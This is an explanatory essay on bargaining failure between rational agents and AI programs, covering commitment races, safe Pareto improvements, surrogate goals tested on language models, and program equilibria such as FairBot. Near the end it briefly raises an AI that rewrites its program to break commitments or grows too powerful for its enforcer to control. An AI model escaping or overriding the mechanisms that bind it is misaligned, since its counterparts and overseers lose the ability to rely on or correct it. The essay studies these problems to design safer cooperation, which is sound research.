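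If people create indivisibility, they might be able to undo it. Sosis, an anthropologist, thinks this is easier for sacred land than for a temple or a relic. People's idea of a sacred land is often abstract and may not match any line on a map, so they can give up some of the physical land and keep the idea whole. From 1972, successive Israeli governments proclaimed that Gaza was eternally united with Israel, yet Israel transferred its governance to the Palestine Liberation Organization in 1993 and dismantled its settlements there in 2005. According to Sosis, the political scientist Monica Toft saw no good reason to think that constructed indivisibility is easier to overcome than the natural kind. Her *Indivisible Territory and Ethnic War* (2001) argues that talks fail when an ethnic minority demands sovereignty over its territory and the state sees that territory as indivisible.

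Powell replied that this line of research may explain why states bargain harder over some issues, but not why they fight, because both sides would still prefer the lottery to a war. His reply is convincing if the states care only about who gets the land. It is weaker if a government has spent years telling its people that the land is theirs by right, because agreeing to a lottery would concede that the other side also has a claim.

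### Tossing a coin between distrustful programs

Two companies' agents might compete for an exclusive patent licence or for control of a single computer system. The companies could often settle the dispute with a payment, or divide the licence by country or by year. But an agent may have no authority to offer a payment, or the prize may be worth more than either company can afford. A lottery could then help, provided that neither agent can rig it.

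Blum (1981), in *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, posed this problem with a story about Alice and Bob, who have just divorced, live in different cities and want to decide who gets the car. Bob does not want to call heads and then hear Alice, at the other end of the line, announce that he has lost. Cryptography lets them produce the random result together. A modern version with 60–40 odds works like this:

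1. A secretly picks a digit from 0 to 9 and attaches a long random string to it. It puts both through a hash function, which turns any data into a short code, and sends B the code.
2. B picks a digit and sends it openly.
3. A reveals its digit and its string, and B checks that they produce the same code.
4. They add the two digits and keep the last digit of the sum. A gets the prize if it is between 0 and 5, and B gets it if it is between 6 and 9.

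If A picked 7 and B picked 8, the sum is 15, so the last digit is 5 and A wins. A cannot change its digit after seeing B's, because finding another input with the same code is practically impossible. B cannot work out A's digit from the code, because it would have to guess the random string as well. As long as one of them picks its digit at random, every result is equally likely, whatever the other does. They therefore do not need a trusted third party to make the draw, and the loser cannot credibly claim the winner rigged it.

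However, A learns the result before B does. If A has lost, it can refuse to reveal its digit and blame a broken connection. *Game Theoretic Notions of Fairness in Multi-Party Coin Toss* notes that two parties cannot guarantee an unbiased toss if one of them can quit early. Spreading the toss over many messages can reduce the advantage of quitting but cannot remove it. The agents could agree that whoever quits loses the prize, but someone would have to enforce that rule.

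Even after a perfect toss, the loser must still let the winner have the prize. If a neutral registry holds the licence and releases it to the winner, the loser has little to gain by objecting. Each side could also put down a deposit, which it would forfeit if it lost the toss and fought anyway. In the example, A's deposit would have to be more than 0.48 and B's more than 0.32, which is what each could expect to gain by fighting. Control of a computer system is harder to transfer if the loser already runs it and can lock the winner out.

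Like Powell, Clifton treats drawing lots for a holy site as a commitment problem, but also lists "indivisibility and inability to randomize" as a separate cause of conflict. The reason is a 2010 result by Kalai and colleagues about games in which everyone knows everything relevant. Agents in such games can reach any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself, but they may need to be able to make conditional commitments, whose content depends on what the other side has committed to, and to base their actions on a shared random result.

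Agents could be able to make binding contracts but have no way to share the value of the prize. Suppose a court would enforce any contract that A and B signed, but the law banned lotteries and they had nothing else to trade. Every contract would then have to name one winner, and the other side would rather fight than sign it, so stronger enforcement would not help. Powell avoids this case by assuming that the two sides can draw lots. The cryptographic coin toss makes his assumption reasonable for programs that can exchange messages, as long as a contract can penalise quitting. The agents could still fail to reach a deal if their principals forbid them to gamble.

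## Clashing demands and failures to coordinate

Even when two agents know everything relevant and can bind themselves to any deal, their negotiations can break down because each insists on a different deal. Clifton calls this miscoordination.

Suppose two agents, A and B, have $100 to divide. Each makes one final choice, without seeing the other's, to hold out for $70 or yield. A's payoff is listed first.

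| | B holds out | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| A holds out | 0, 0 | 70, 30 |
| A yields | 30, 70 | 50, 50 |

Game theorists call this kind of game Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If A thinks B will hold out with probability q, A expects 70(1 − q) from holding out and 30q + 50(1 − q) from yielding. Holding out is better for A if q is below 0.4.

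If A thinks there is a 30% chance that B will hold out, A expects $49 from holding out and $44 from yielding, so it holds out. If B believes the same about A, it also holds out, and they both get nothing. Each agent makes the best choice given its beliefs, but both beliefs are badly wrong.

The game has three equilibria. In two of them, one agent holds out and the other yields, so nothing is wasted. In the third, each agent holds out at random 40% of the time, so both hold out 16% of the time, and each averages $42.

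### Why Fearon and Powell set the problem aside

Fearon dismissed coordination failure as an explanation for preemptive war. Some scholars had described such a war as a "stag hunt", in which neither state wants to attack a peaceful opponent, but each would attack if it expected the other to. Fearon thought that two states could easily solve this by talking if coordination were their only problem. The economist Thomas Schelling had suggested that two sides' fears of a surprise attack could reinforce each other, but Powell had argued in 1989 that this does not happen between rational opponents.

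Fearon later suggested to Powell that coordination problems might also explain why states fight costly wars. Powell accepted in a footnote that some games have both peaceful and violent equilibria, but he thought this explained little without a good theory of why players would end up in an equilibrium that is worse for all of them.

Fearon's argument works better for the stag hunt than for the $100 game. In a stag hunt, both sides like the same outcome best, so they can agree on it and neither gains by breaking the agreement. In the $100 game, each agent wants the other to believe that it will hold out, so neither can trust what the other says about its plans.

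Powell's objection assumes that rational players end up in some equilibrium. Clifton replies that rationality does not guarantee this. A rational agent does what is best given its beliefs, but an equilibrium also requires those beliefs to match what the other agent does. Two agents that have never met may have little to base their beliefs on.

Still, Fearon was right that talking helps when agents can change their minds. If both ask for $70 and can then try again, they lose only time. They lose the whole $100 only if neither can back down.

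### When binding yourself backfires

Schelling saw bargaining as a struggle to convince the other side that you are committed. If A can visibly bind itself to holding out before B chooses, B does best by yielding, and A gets $70. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) gives the example of a union leader who has repeatedly promised to resign unless wages rise by 50%. The leader would find it very hard to accept much less. But the employer may have made a similar promise, which could prevent a deal.

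Vincent Crawford, another economist, first turned Schelling's idea into a formal model in 1982. A simple example shows how attempts to commit can cause breakdowns even when both sides' beliefs are correct. Suppose each agent can announce that it will hold out, and the announcement has a 30% chance of binding it. Otherwise the agent is free to back down, and does. If B stays silent, A expects 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 50 = $56 from announcing and $50 from staying silent. If B announces, A expects $45.50 from announcing too and $44 from staying silent. Each agent therefore does better by announcing, whatever the other does. But when both announce, both are bound 9% of the time and reach no deal, so each averages $45.50 instead of the $50 it would get if both stayed silent.

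Better commitment devices make a breakdown more likely, but only up to a point. If announcements never bound anyone, the agents would always split the money evenly. As the chance that an announcement binds rises to 40%, the chance of a breakdown rises to 16%. Above 40%, in the equilibrium where both agents behave alike, each makes an announcement only some of the time, and the chance of a breakdown stays at 16%.

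AI agents might be able to bind themselves quickly, for example by changing their own code. Clifton points to what some researchers call the commitment races problem. An agent that commits first can force the other to adapt, so each has a reason to hurry. But an agent that hurries commits before it learns what the other wants or whether the other has already committed.

Racing to commit first is worthwhile only if the other side would then give way. If B would ignore any commitment A made just to exploit B, A would gain nothing by rushing. But a policy of ignoring such commitments is itself a commitment. If A has already committed to demanding $70 and B refuses on principle to take less than $50, they both get nothing.

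Clifton lists a gentler response, proposed by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, for agents that disagree about what is fair. An agent that considers $50 out of $100 fair can accept an offer of $30 with 70% probability. The other agent then expects 0.7 × 70 = $49 from demanding $70, so it would do better to ask for $50. If it asks for $52, accepting 95% of the time is enough to make that demand unprofitable too. Small disagreements about fairness therefore cause few breakdowns. But if the other agent cannot change its demand of $70, the first agent gets $21 on average, when it could have had $30 by always accepting.

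In Pei's own model, commitment can also protect a fair deal. In each round, two players divide a prize, and each can either stay flexible or give up a small part of their payoff to commit to a demand of at least half. If their demands clash, they lose that round's prize. If only one player commits, the other gets what is left. If both stay flexible, they divide the prize as they did in the last round without a clash.

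When precedent plays no role, players never commit to demanding less than the whole prize. Suppose two flexible players would split $100 evenly. Against a flexible opponent, always demanding $75 earns $75. Demanding all $100 three quarters of the time and staying flexible otherwise earns an average of 0.75 × $100 + 0.25 × $50 = $87.50. Against an opponent that demands everything, both plans earn nothing, but a quarter of the time the second plan avoids the cost of committing.

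Precedent changes this because a player who gives in now weakens its later position. Pei proves that if the players are patient and committing lowers their payoffs only slightly, there are equilibria in which both commit to demanding exactly half in almost every round, to avoid being exploited. Occasionally one of them stays flexible to avoid the loss from committing, or demands everything in the hope that the other is flexible. But Pei proves only that such equilibria exist, and the players must still coordinate on one of them. The result also doesn't apply to two agents that meet only once.

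### Is the list of causes complete?

In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni consider whether advanced AI systems would avoid harmful conflict without special help. They list the ways rational agents, which they define as agents that maximise their expected utility, can reach an inefficient outcome.

| Cause | Does an efficient equilibrium exist? | Example |
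|---|---|---|
| Private information that agents cannot or will not disclose | No | A demands too much because it does not know B's costs |
| Inability to commit to a deal | No | The Prisoner's Dilemma |
| An indivisible prize and no way to randomise | No | A holy site, if the sides cannot draw lots |
| Playing an inefficient equilibrium | Yes | Both states attack in a stag hunt |
| Miscoordination | Yes | Both agents hold out for $70 |
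| Fear that the other side will punish cooperation | Yes | An agent submits a program that always cheats |

Clifton argues informally that the list is exhaustive. The result by Kalai and colleagues implies that a game has an efficient equilibrium if the agents know everything relevant, can make conditional commitments and can randomise together. So if a game has no efficient equilibrium, the agents must lack one of those abilities or some of the information. If it does have one, the agents can miss it only by playing a worse equilibrium or by not playing an equilibrium at all.

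The last cause in the table requires an unusual game. Suppose two agents submit programs to play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each can also punish the other, leaving it worse off than if both had cheated. An agent could submit a program that cooperates with other cooperative programs. But if it fears that the other agent's program punishes such programs and merely cheats against programs that always cheat, it may submit one that always cheats. Clifton considers this implausible but cannot rule it out.

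Clifton also thinks agents are unlikely to settle on an inefficient equilibrium when a better one exists, but this is less convincing. The third equilibrium of the $100 game, in which both agents hold out 40% of the time, is inefficient. Yet if the agents are identical and cannot communicate, they have no way to decide which of them should yield, and this is the only equilibrium that treats them alike. Two copies of the same model could easily be in this position. They could toss a coin to decide who yields, but only if they can arrange this beforehand.

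The taxonomy holds up well as a list of causes for perfectly rational agents, largely because its categories come from yes-or-no questions. It does not cover agents that miscalculate, so it leaves out most of the losses in Liang and Xu's experiments. It also does not include estimates of how common each cause is.

Its most useful claim is that miscoordination would continue even after improvements that could remove the other main causes of failed deals. Even if agents could prove everything about themselves and bind themselves to anything, they would sometimes have to commit before knowing what the other had committed to. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to limit the damage when demands clash.

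### Improving a game without agreeing how to play it

The agents could solve the $100 game by agreeing on an even split before playing, but they may not agree if each expects to do better by playing. Suppose each thinks there is only a 10% chance that the other will hold out. Each then expects $63 from playing, and no split of $100 gives both of them that much. An agent could also claim to expect $63 without believing it, to get a better offer.

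Another possible remedy, making a breakdown less harmful, can leave both agents worse off. Suppose the agents arrange to get $20 each, instead of nothing, if both hold out. Holding out is now less risky, so it is the better choice whenever the other agent's chance of holding out is below two thirds, up from 40%. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each holds out two thirds of the time and averages about $37, down from $42.

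In 2022, the computer scientists Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a way around both problems, called a safe Pareto improvement. This is a change to a game that leaves no player worse off, and can leave some better off, however they would have played the original. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) illustrates the difficulty of comparing games with a choice between letting two people play Chicken and giving them $5 each. Which is better normally depends on how they would play Chicken. People can know that a safe Pareto improvement is better than the original game without predicting how the original would be played.

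Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, build such improvements from "token games", in which each player writes down a move that has no effect by itself. The players commit beforehand to what they will actually do for each combination of moves. They choose these commitments so that each player's payoffs in the new game are the old ones multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. This keeps the incentives the same, so the players should make the same choices as before, but for higher payoffs.

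To see how this works in the $100 game, suppose B owns a patent that would raise the total to $120 if A could use it. B would never hand it over for nothing, so by default it goes unused. The agents can now replace every payoff v with 0.5v + 35:

| | B writes "hold out" | B writes "yield" |
|---|---|---|
| A writes "hold out" | 35, 35 | 70, 50 |
| A writes "yield" | 50, 70 | 60, 60 |

In three of the four cases, the agents use the patent and make payments to reach these amounts. If both write "hold out", they draw lots. They then have a 7/12 chance of sharing the $120 evenly and otherwise get nothing, so each gets $35 on average. They have to keep some risk of a breakdown because holding out would otherwise become more tempting than before. With this risk, holding out still earns an agent more only if the other agent's chance of holding out is below 40%.

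No payoff is lower than before and most are higher, so both agents should accept the new game whatever they expect the other to do. If each still thinks the other has a 10% chance of holding out, its expected payoff rises from $63 to $66.50. They will average $35 each, which is less than they expect but better than getting nothing, as they would have before.

Without the patent, this method fails. Every outcome except the breakdown already uses the full $100, so the agent that yields can get more only if the other gets less. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest bringing in an outside investor. The agents commit to dividing the money as in the original game unless both write "hold out", in which case the investor gets all $100. The investor pays for this right in advance, and the agents share the payment. If the investor expects both to hold out 16% of the time, the right is worth $16. Each agent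 then averages $42 from the game plus $8 from the investor, for a total of $50, as much as if they had never clashed.

The investor must have no influence over the agents, since it would profit from encouraging them to hold out. The agents must not have made other commitments before the sale, because they could raise the price by promising to be stubborn. They also should not learn the price until they have played, in case it changes what they expect of each other.

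All of these schemes need binding commitments, and they assume that players treat two games with the same structure alike. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) formally assumes that the outcomes of two such games correspond once players have ruled out moves that are always worse than another. This is plausible for agents that care only about payoffs, but a language model might also respond to a game's wording. It could then hold out more often in the token game than it would have in the original.

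Agents might also turn down a safe Pareto improvement because they want a different one. In the patent example, another version could give more of the extra $20 to B. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem. It is a new bargaining problem, so the agents can again make clashing demands. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on 50,000 random games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Allowing the players to pay each other made safe improvements much more common and more valuable, but it also tended to make choosing between them harder, since any extra money one player receives is paid by the other.

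### Surrogate goals

Sometimes one side can protect itself without the other's agreement. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, give the example of Bob, whose AI agent makes business decisions for him. A competitor, Alice, threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out her threat, she wastes $100 and Bob loses customers.

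Bob can give his agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal meant to attract threats away from what he cares about. For example, he might make the agent care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her spending it on the adverts. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way and at the same cost. If the agent refuses and she burns it, Bob loses nothing. If the adverts would cost Bob $500 and his agent refuses 40% of such threats, the surrogate goal saves him up to $200 per threat on average.

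Unlike paying Alice to leave him alone, this approach does not require Bob to work out how likely she is to threaten him. It also leaves Alice no worse off, which makes it less confrontational than refusing every threat. But she must believe that the agent really cares about the burned money. If the agent is more willing to refuse a harmless threat to burn money than a threat to the adverts, she should go back to threatening the adverts.

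Even if the surrogate goal works perfectly, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. Bob could give her one by making his agent slightly less likely to give in to threats about adverts. However, if Alice has not noticed or does not understand the surrogate goal, she may still make threats about adverts, and Bob's agent will refuse more often, exposing him to more harm. A threatener that wants to hurt Bob as an end in itself would not accept the substitute.

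Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether the older language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could adopt such a goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly surrogate threat to burn money, and compared how often the models gave in to each. Telling a model to adopt the goal worked poorly, but a three-step method worked much better. The model first decided whether a message contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote it as an ordinary threat, and then responded to the rewritten version in a fresh conversation, where it could not see that the original threat was harmless. Training the model on examples worked about as well but had more side effects.

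The researchers also had to fix the models' ordinary behaviour before they could run the test. Some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats, while others often gave in to pointless ones, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. A surrogate goal copies an agent's existing responses to threats, so it cannot correct bad responses.

### Programs that renegotiate

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) shows why agents might clash even if they can read each other's source code. Suppose two AI assistants, A and B, are scheduling a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to A and 1 to B, slot 2 is worth 1 to A and 3 to B, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If they choose different slots, there is no meeting and both get 0.

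Each side submits a program that can read the other's program before choosing. A thinks that B's program will probably ask for slot 2 but give way to any program that always insists on slot 1, so A submits one that does. B reasons the same way and submits one that always insists on slot 2. The meeting doesn't happen, even though the programs can read each other perfectly, because A and B had to choose them beforehand.

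Clifton suggests that agents could prepare for such clashes with layers of commitments: if their first commitments are incompatible, they try a second bargaining process, and so on. DiGiovanni and colleagues turn this idea into a program that works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program can also renegotiate. If not, it follows its own default program.
2. If so, it works out what the two default programs would do against each other.
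3. If the result is wasteful, it compares the better outcomes that the two programs propose instead.
4. If they propose the same outcome, it plays its part in that outcome. Otherwise, it does what its default program would have done.

Adding renegotiation in this way leaves neither side worse off, for any pair of default programs. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that each player can switch to a renegotiating program without expecting to do worse, as long as that player is certain that the other side will not punish it for being willing to renegotiate.

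The two programs could still propose different improvements. For example, whenever they clash, A might propose slot 1 and B might propose slot 2. To make agreement more likely, each program can list several outcomes it would accept, and a shared rule then picks one on both lists. The players must use the same rule, but DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that the players have no reason to disagree about which one, because each can adjust its list to get the same result under any rule.

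With these lists, each player is guaranteed at least the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome. In the scheduling game, the efficient outcomes are slots 1 and 2, and each player gets 1 from the one it likes less. Each is therefore guaranteed at least 1, which both can get by meeting in slot 3.

A player can safely offer this minimum because it gives the other side no more than that side would get in its own worst efficient outcome, so the other side has no new reason to hold out. But if A always listed slot 3, the shared rule might choose it even when B would have accepted slot 1. A should therefore add slot 3 only against programs with which it would otherwise do worse.

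The guaranteed minimum can be zero for both sides, as when one efficient outcome gives all $100 to one side and another gives it all to the other. More rounds of renegotiation may not help much. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that if each side expects the other to concede almost everything in the final round, both may offer only tiny improvements until then and end up barely above the minimum.

Their proofs also assume that both sides know all the payoffs and can recognise each other's renegotiation code. An agent might still refuse to renegotiate if it judged that others might treat its willingness as weakness and demand more. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider this implausible when both sides submit their programs at the same time. But if one side moves first, its willingness to renegotiate could reveal some of its private information.

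Agents who expect to renegotiate may also choose more aggressive default programs. In the $100 game, suppose the agents can fall back on the lowest efficient payoff, $30 each, whenever both hold out. An agent facing a hold-out then gets $30 whether or not it yields, while an agent facing one that yields gets $70 by holding out and $50 by yielding. Holding out is never worse, so both do it. They end up with $30 each, less than the $42 they would average without the fallback in the equilibrium where both use the same strategy. The problem would disappear if they could count on renegotiating to an even split, but that would require them to have already solved the problem of which deal to choose.

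## Conditional commitments and shared source code

In the data swap, the agents get 2 each if both are honest and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose A promises real data and its developer makes it unable to cheat. B can then get 2 by being honest or 3 by cheating, so B cheats and A gets 0, less than it would have had without the commitment. A's promise fails even though it is binding, because B still gains by cheating.

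A conditional commitment deals with both temptations. Suppose A binds itself to send real data if B has made the same commitment, and junk otherwise. If B makes the commitment too, both get 2. If not, A sends junk and B gets at most 1. B therefore does best by making the commitment, and the same reasoning applies to A.

Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, give the example of a divorcing couple whose settlement is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each spouse can represent themselves, hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or hire a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. With the payoffs above, a spouse with a flexible lawyer gets 2 against another flexible lawyer, 1 against a tough lawyer or an aggressive spouse, and 3 against a spouse who cooperates without a lawyer. Hiring a flexible lawyer is safe because no other choice does better,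 whatever the other spouse does.

A legal contract is also a conditional commitment, since it binds each party only if the other has signed. Agents can also use a mediator, a trusted third party that acts for anyone who signs up. If both agents in the data swap sign up, the mediator sends real data for both. If only one does, the mediator sends junk for that agent. The mediator only has to know who signed up, whereas a court has to find out afterwards who kept the contract. Shops make conditional commitments when they advertise that they will match any competitor's price. This can hurt their customers, because a shop gains nothing by undercutting competitors that automatically match its price, so they can all charge the monopoly price.

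Conditional promises can be circular. If both agents promise to match each other's actions, they could both be honest or both cheat without breaking their promises. If one promises to match and the other promises to do the opposite, no pair of actions keeps both promises. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by having each side's commitment device respond to the other side's device rather than to the other side's action. In a divorce, for instance, a flexible lawyer only needs to know what kind of lawyer the other spouse has hired.

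Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, let players set conditions on each other's actions. If no outcome meets the conditions, or several do and none of those is best for everyone, all players get the worst payoff in the game. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is then an equilibrium. But with four or more players, every other outcome is an equilibrium too, because the players can choose conditions that give everyone the worst payoff if anyone departs from the plan.

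### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's source code and then picks an action for its player. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) calls a set of programs a program equilibrium if no player would gain by replacing only their own program. The paper relies on an observation by the mathematician John von Neumann that a program is both a set of instructions and a text that other programs can read.

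For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Tennenholtz proposed a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and cheats otherwise. Suppose B submits this program. If A submits it too, the texts match and both get 2. If A submits anything else, B's program cheats, and A gets 1 if its own program cheats or 0 if it cooperates. A therefore has no reason to submit a different program.

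Tennenholtz extended this to games with any number of players. Each program includes a list of punishments, and if one player submits a different program, the other programs punish that player. The harshest punishment holds the player to its threat point, which is the most it can get when all the others try to keep its payoff down. In the data swap, the threat point is 1. Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can give the players any payoffs they could produce by choosing their actions independently, at random if necessary, as long as each player gets at least its threat point.

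Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, trace the idea of program games back to 1984, while van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit the idea to a 1988 paper by Howard. AI has made these games less abstract. Oesterheld told Filan (2026), in *49*, an episode of the AXRP podcast, that program games could be quite a literal model of how AI systems interact. For example, a charity could publish the code of the AI system that decides how much it donates to other charities.

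Tennenholtz's program is fragile, however. If one player's copy contains an extra space, the texts don't match, so both programs cheat and the players get 1 each. The same happens if one programmer writes "if the programs are the same, cooperate, otherwise cheat" and the other writes "if the programs are different, cheat, otherwise cooperate". Two copies of the same AI model would pass the test, and two companies could agree on the exact text beforehand, but agents written separately by two teams would almost certainly fail.

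Looser tests of a program's text can be easy to fool. Oesterheld recalled an early tournament in which some programs checked whether the opponent's code contained a particular word. He thought the winning program contained such words and cheated anyway.

### Cooperating when there is a proof

A more robust program would respond to what the other program does rather than how its code is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, LaVictoire and colleagues, 2014) describes programs that use mathematical proof to do this. One of them, FairBot, searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and cheats otherwise.

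As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. An opponent can get a payoff of 2 by provably cooperating, but can't get 3 by exploiting FairBot. The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, which seems to require an endless chain of proofs about proofs.

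They do cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns formal systems that can reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove that "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P. The argument for two FairBots goes like this:

1. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate.
2. If P had a proof, each program could find a proof that the other cooperates. Both would then cooperate, so P would be true.
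3. The proof system can carry out the reasoning in step 2, so it can prove that if P has a proof, then P is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P.
5. Both programs find a proof that the other cooperates, so they cooperate.

A real program has to stop searching for proofs at some point. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two such programs still cooperate if they search through long enough proofs. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues have since checked this result with the proof assistant Lean in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026).

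Duclaux and colleagues also showed that a program that cheats unless it finds a proof of cooperation will exploit one that cooperates unless it finds a proof of cheating, provided they search equally long. Swapping "cooperate" and "cheat" throughout the code turns either program into the other, so the two must take opposite actions. No opponent can exploit the first program, so it must be the one that cheats. It gets 3 and the second gets 0. Cheating is therefore a much safer default when a search finds no proof.

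Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. This is a serious limitation because most advanced AI agents are built on such networks. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) propose that agents write their strategies as readable code, which a language model can then interpret.

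### Cooperating by simulation

Another way to find out what a program will do is to run it. But if two programs each begin by simulating the other, neither ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability e. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the other's move.

Suppose two of these programs meet. The first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first again, and so on. At each level, there is a chance e that the program cooperates without running another simulation, so the chain eventually ends. If e is 5%, the chain has 19 simulations on average. The innermost program cooperates and every program above it copies that choice, so both players always get 2.

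Now suppose A submits a program that always cheats. With probability e, Oesterheld's program cooperates anyway and A gets 3. Otherwise, it sees A cheat in the simulation and cheats too, so A gets 1. On average, A gets

3e + 1(1 − e) = 1 + 2e.

This is less than 2 as long as e is below one half. With e at 5%, cheating earns A only 1.1.

A could also cheat only some of the time. If its program cooperates with probability p, Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability q = e + (1 − e)p. A's average payoff is then

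1 + 2q − p = 1 + 2e + (1 − 2e)p.

If e is below one half, this rises with p, so A does best by always cooperating.

Oesterheld compared his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. The chance of a further simulation, 1 − e, plays the same role as δ in the monthly data swap, where honesty was worthwhile if δ was at least one half. Two programs can therefore achieve in a single swap the kind of cooperation that would otherwise require repeated dealings.

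Unlike FairBot, Oesterheld's program can lose a little to a program that always cheats. Its player gets 1 − e on average, when it could have had 1. A smaller e reduces this loss but requires more computing. If e is 1%, the program needs 99 simulations on average.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that FairBot, which uses proof, and Oesterheld's program, which uses simulation, cooperate with each other. Their programmers therefore don't have to agree on a method or write identical programs. If FairBot could prove that Oesterheld's program cooperates, FairBot would cooperate, and Oesterheld's program would then cooperate too, either outright or by copying FairBot. By Löb's theorem, it follows that the proof exists.

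Simulation is harder with three or more players. A program that faces two others may need to simulate both. If e is the chance that a program acts without simulating, each simulation then starts 2(1 − e) more on average. This is more than one when e is below one half, so the simulations can multiply forever. Cooper and colleagues solved this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. If the first number is below e, a program acts at once. Otherwise, it simulates every program with numbers removed from the start of the list. Each simulation therefore has fewer numbers left before the first one below e, and the process must end. These programs can support any payoffs above the players' threat points. No simulation-based program can support all the payoffs that Tennenholtz's programs can without a shared list.

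### The commitment folk theorem

Kalai and colleagues worked out how much conditional commitments of any kind could achieve. Their theorem covers games in which two players each have a finite number of actions and both know all the payoffs. The players choose their commitment devices simultaneously, and each device can respond to the other. Commitment is voluntary, so a player can also act without a device and keep its action private.

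They proved that for any such game, a single set of devices can support every deal that gives each player at least its threat point, including deals in which the players draw lots. Game theorists call results like this folk theorems because many of them knew the original one, about repeated games, before anyone published it.

In the proof, each device contains a joint plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. The plan lists one or more outcomes with a probability for each. If the two plans are identical, the devices add the two numbers, drop anything before the decimal point, and use the result to pick an outcome from the plan. If the plans differ, each device takes its fallback action.

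Suppose two agents can each fight for a prize worth 10 or give it up. If both fight, they get 2 each. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If neither fights, both get nothing. Their devices can carry a plan that gives each agent the prize with a 50% chance. Each agent submits a number between 0 and 1, and A wins if the fractional part of the sum is below 0.5. If A submits 0.8 and B submits 0.5, the sum is 1.3, so the fractional part is 0.3 and A wins. As in the coin toss by telephone, neither side can influence the odds if the other picks its number at random. If A submits a different plan to get better odds, B's device fights and A gets at most 2, instead of an average of 5.

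Tennenholtz's programs do worse in this game because they randomise independently. Sometimes both fight and sometimes both give up, so each can average at most 3.125 in a symmetric equilibrium.

### First strikes and growing rivals

Conditional commitments can remove the danger of a first strike. The payoffs in the earlier example, if the two sides split the prize evenly when both stay peaceful, are:

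| | B stays peaceful | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A stays peaceful | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.15, 0.55 |
| A attacks | 0.55, 0.15 | 0.35, 0.35 |

If only A commits to peace, B attacks and gets 0.55. But suppose each side hands its forces to a program that stays peaceful only if the other program does too. If B submits a program that attacks, A's program reads its code and attacks at the same moment, so B gets only 0.35. Since each side gets 0.35 if both attack, the programs can support any peaceful split that gives each side between 0.35 and 0.65.

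This works only if A's program can respond before the first attack lands. If B has forces that its program does not control, B can attack with them and still get 0.55. Duclaux and colleagues proved more generally that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side sees, program equilibria produce the same outcomes as the original game's pure equilibria, in which players don't randomize. Someone must therefore check that the code each side shows is the code it runs.

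A shift in power calls for a different commitment. In the example with a prize in every round, A is about to become much stronger. Suppose A can either limit itself to 40% of each prize or wait and take 90% of each later prize. B can either accept this or attack at once.

| | B accepts | B attacks at once |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps to 40% | 4, 6 | 1, 5 |
| A takes 90% later | 8.1, 1.9 | 1, 5 |

Only A is tempted to break the deal here, so an unconditional promise from A is enough. If A binds itself to 40% before B decides, B gets 6 by accepting and 5 by attacking, so B accepts. In the mountain pass example, B would likewise rather hand over the pass than fight if A could bind itself to ask for no more land.

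But A's commitment has to last much longer than one that prevents a first strike, because it has to bind A in every later round, when A is strong enough to get 90% by breaking it. If A can rewrite its program after the first round, B is in the same position as before and attacks. The theorem assumes that nobody can change or ignore a commitment device, which is hardest to guarantee for an AI that may become too powerful for its enforcer to control.

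### Too many equilibria

Kalai and colleagues showed that good outcomes can be equilibria, but so can bad ones. If B's program always cheats in the data swap, A gets at most 1 whatever it submits, so both players submitting programs that always cheat is an equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues proved that every pure equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium when each player submits a program that always plays its part. The players should be able to leave the cheating equilibrium easily, because A could submit FairBot instead and still get 1. If B did the same, they would both get 2.

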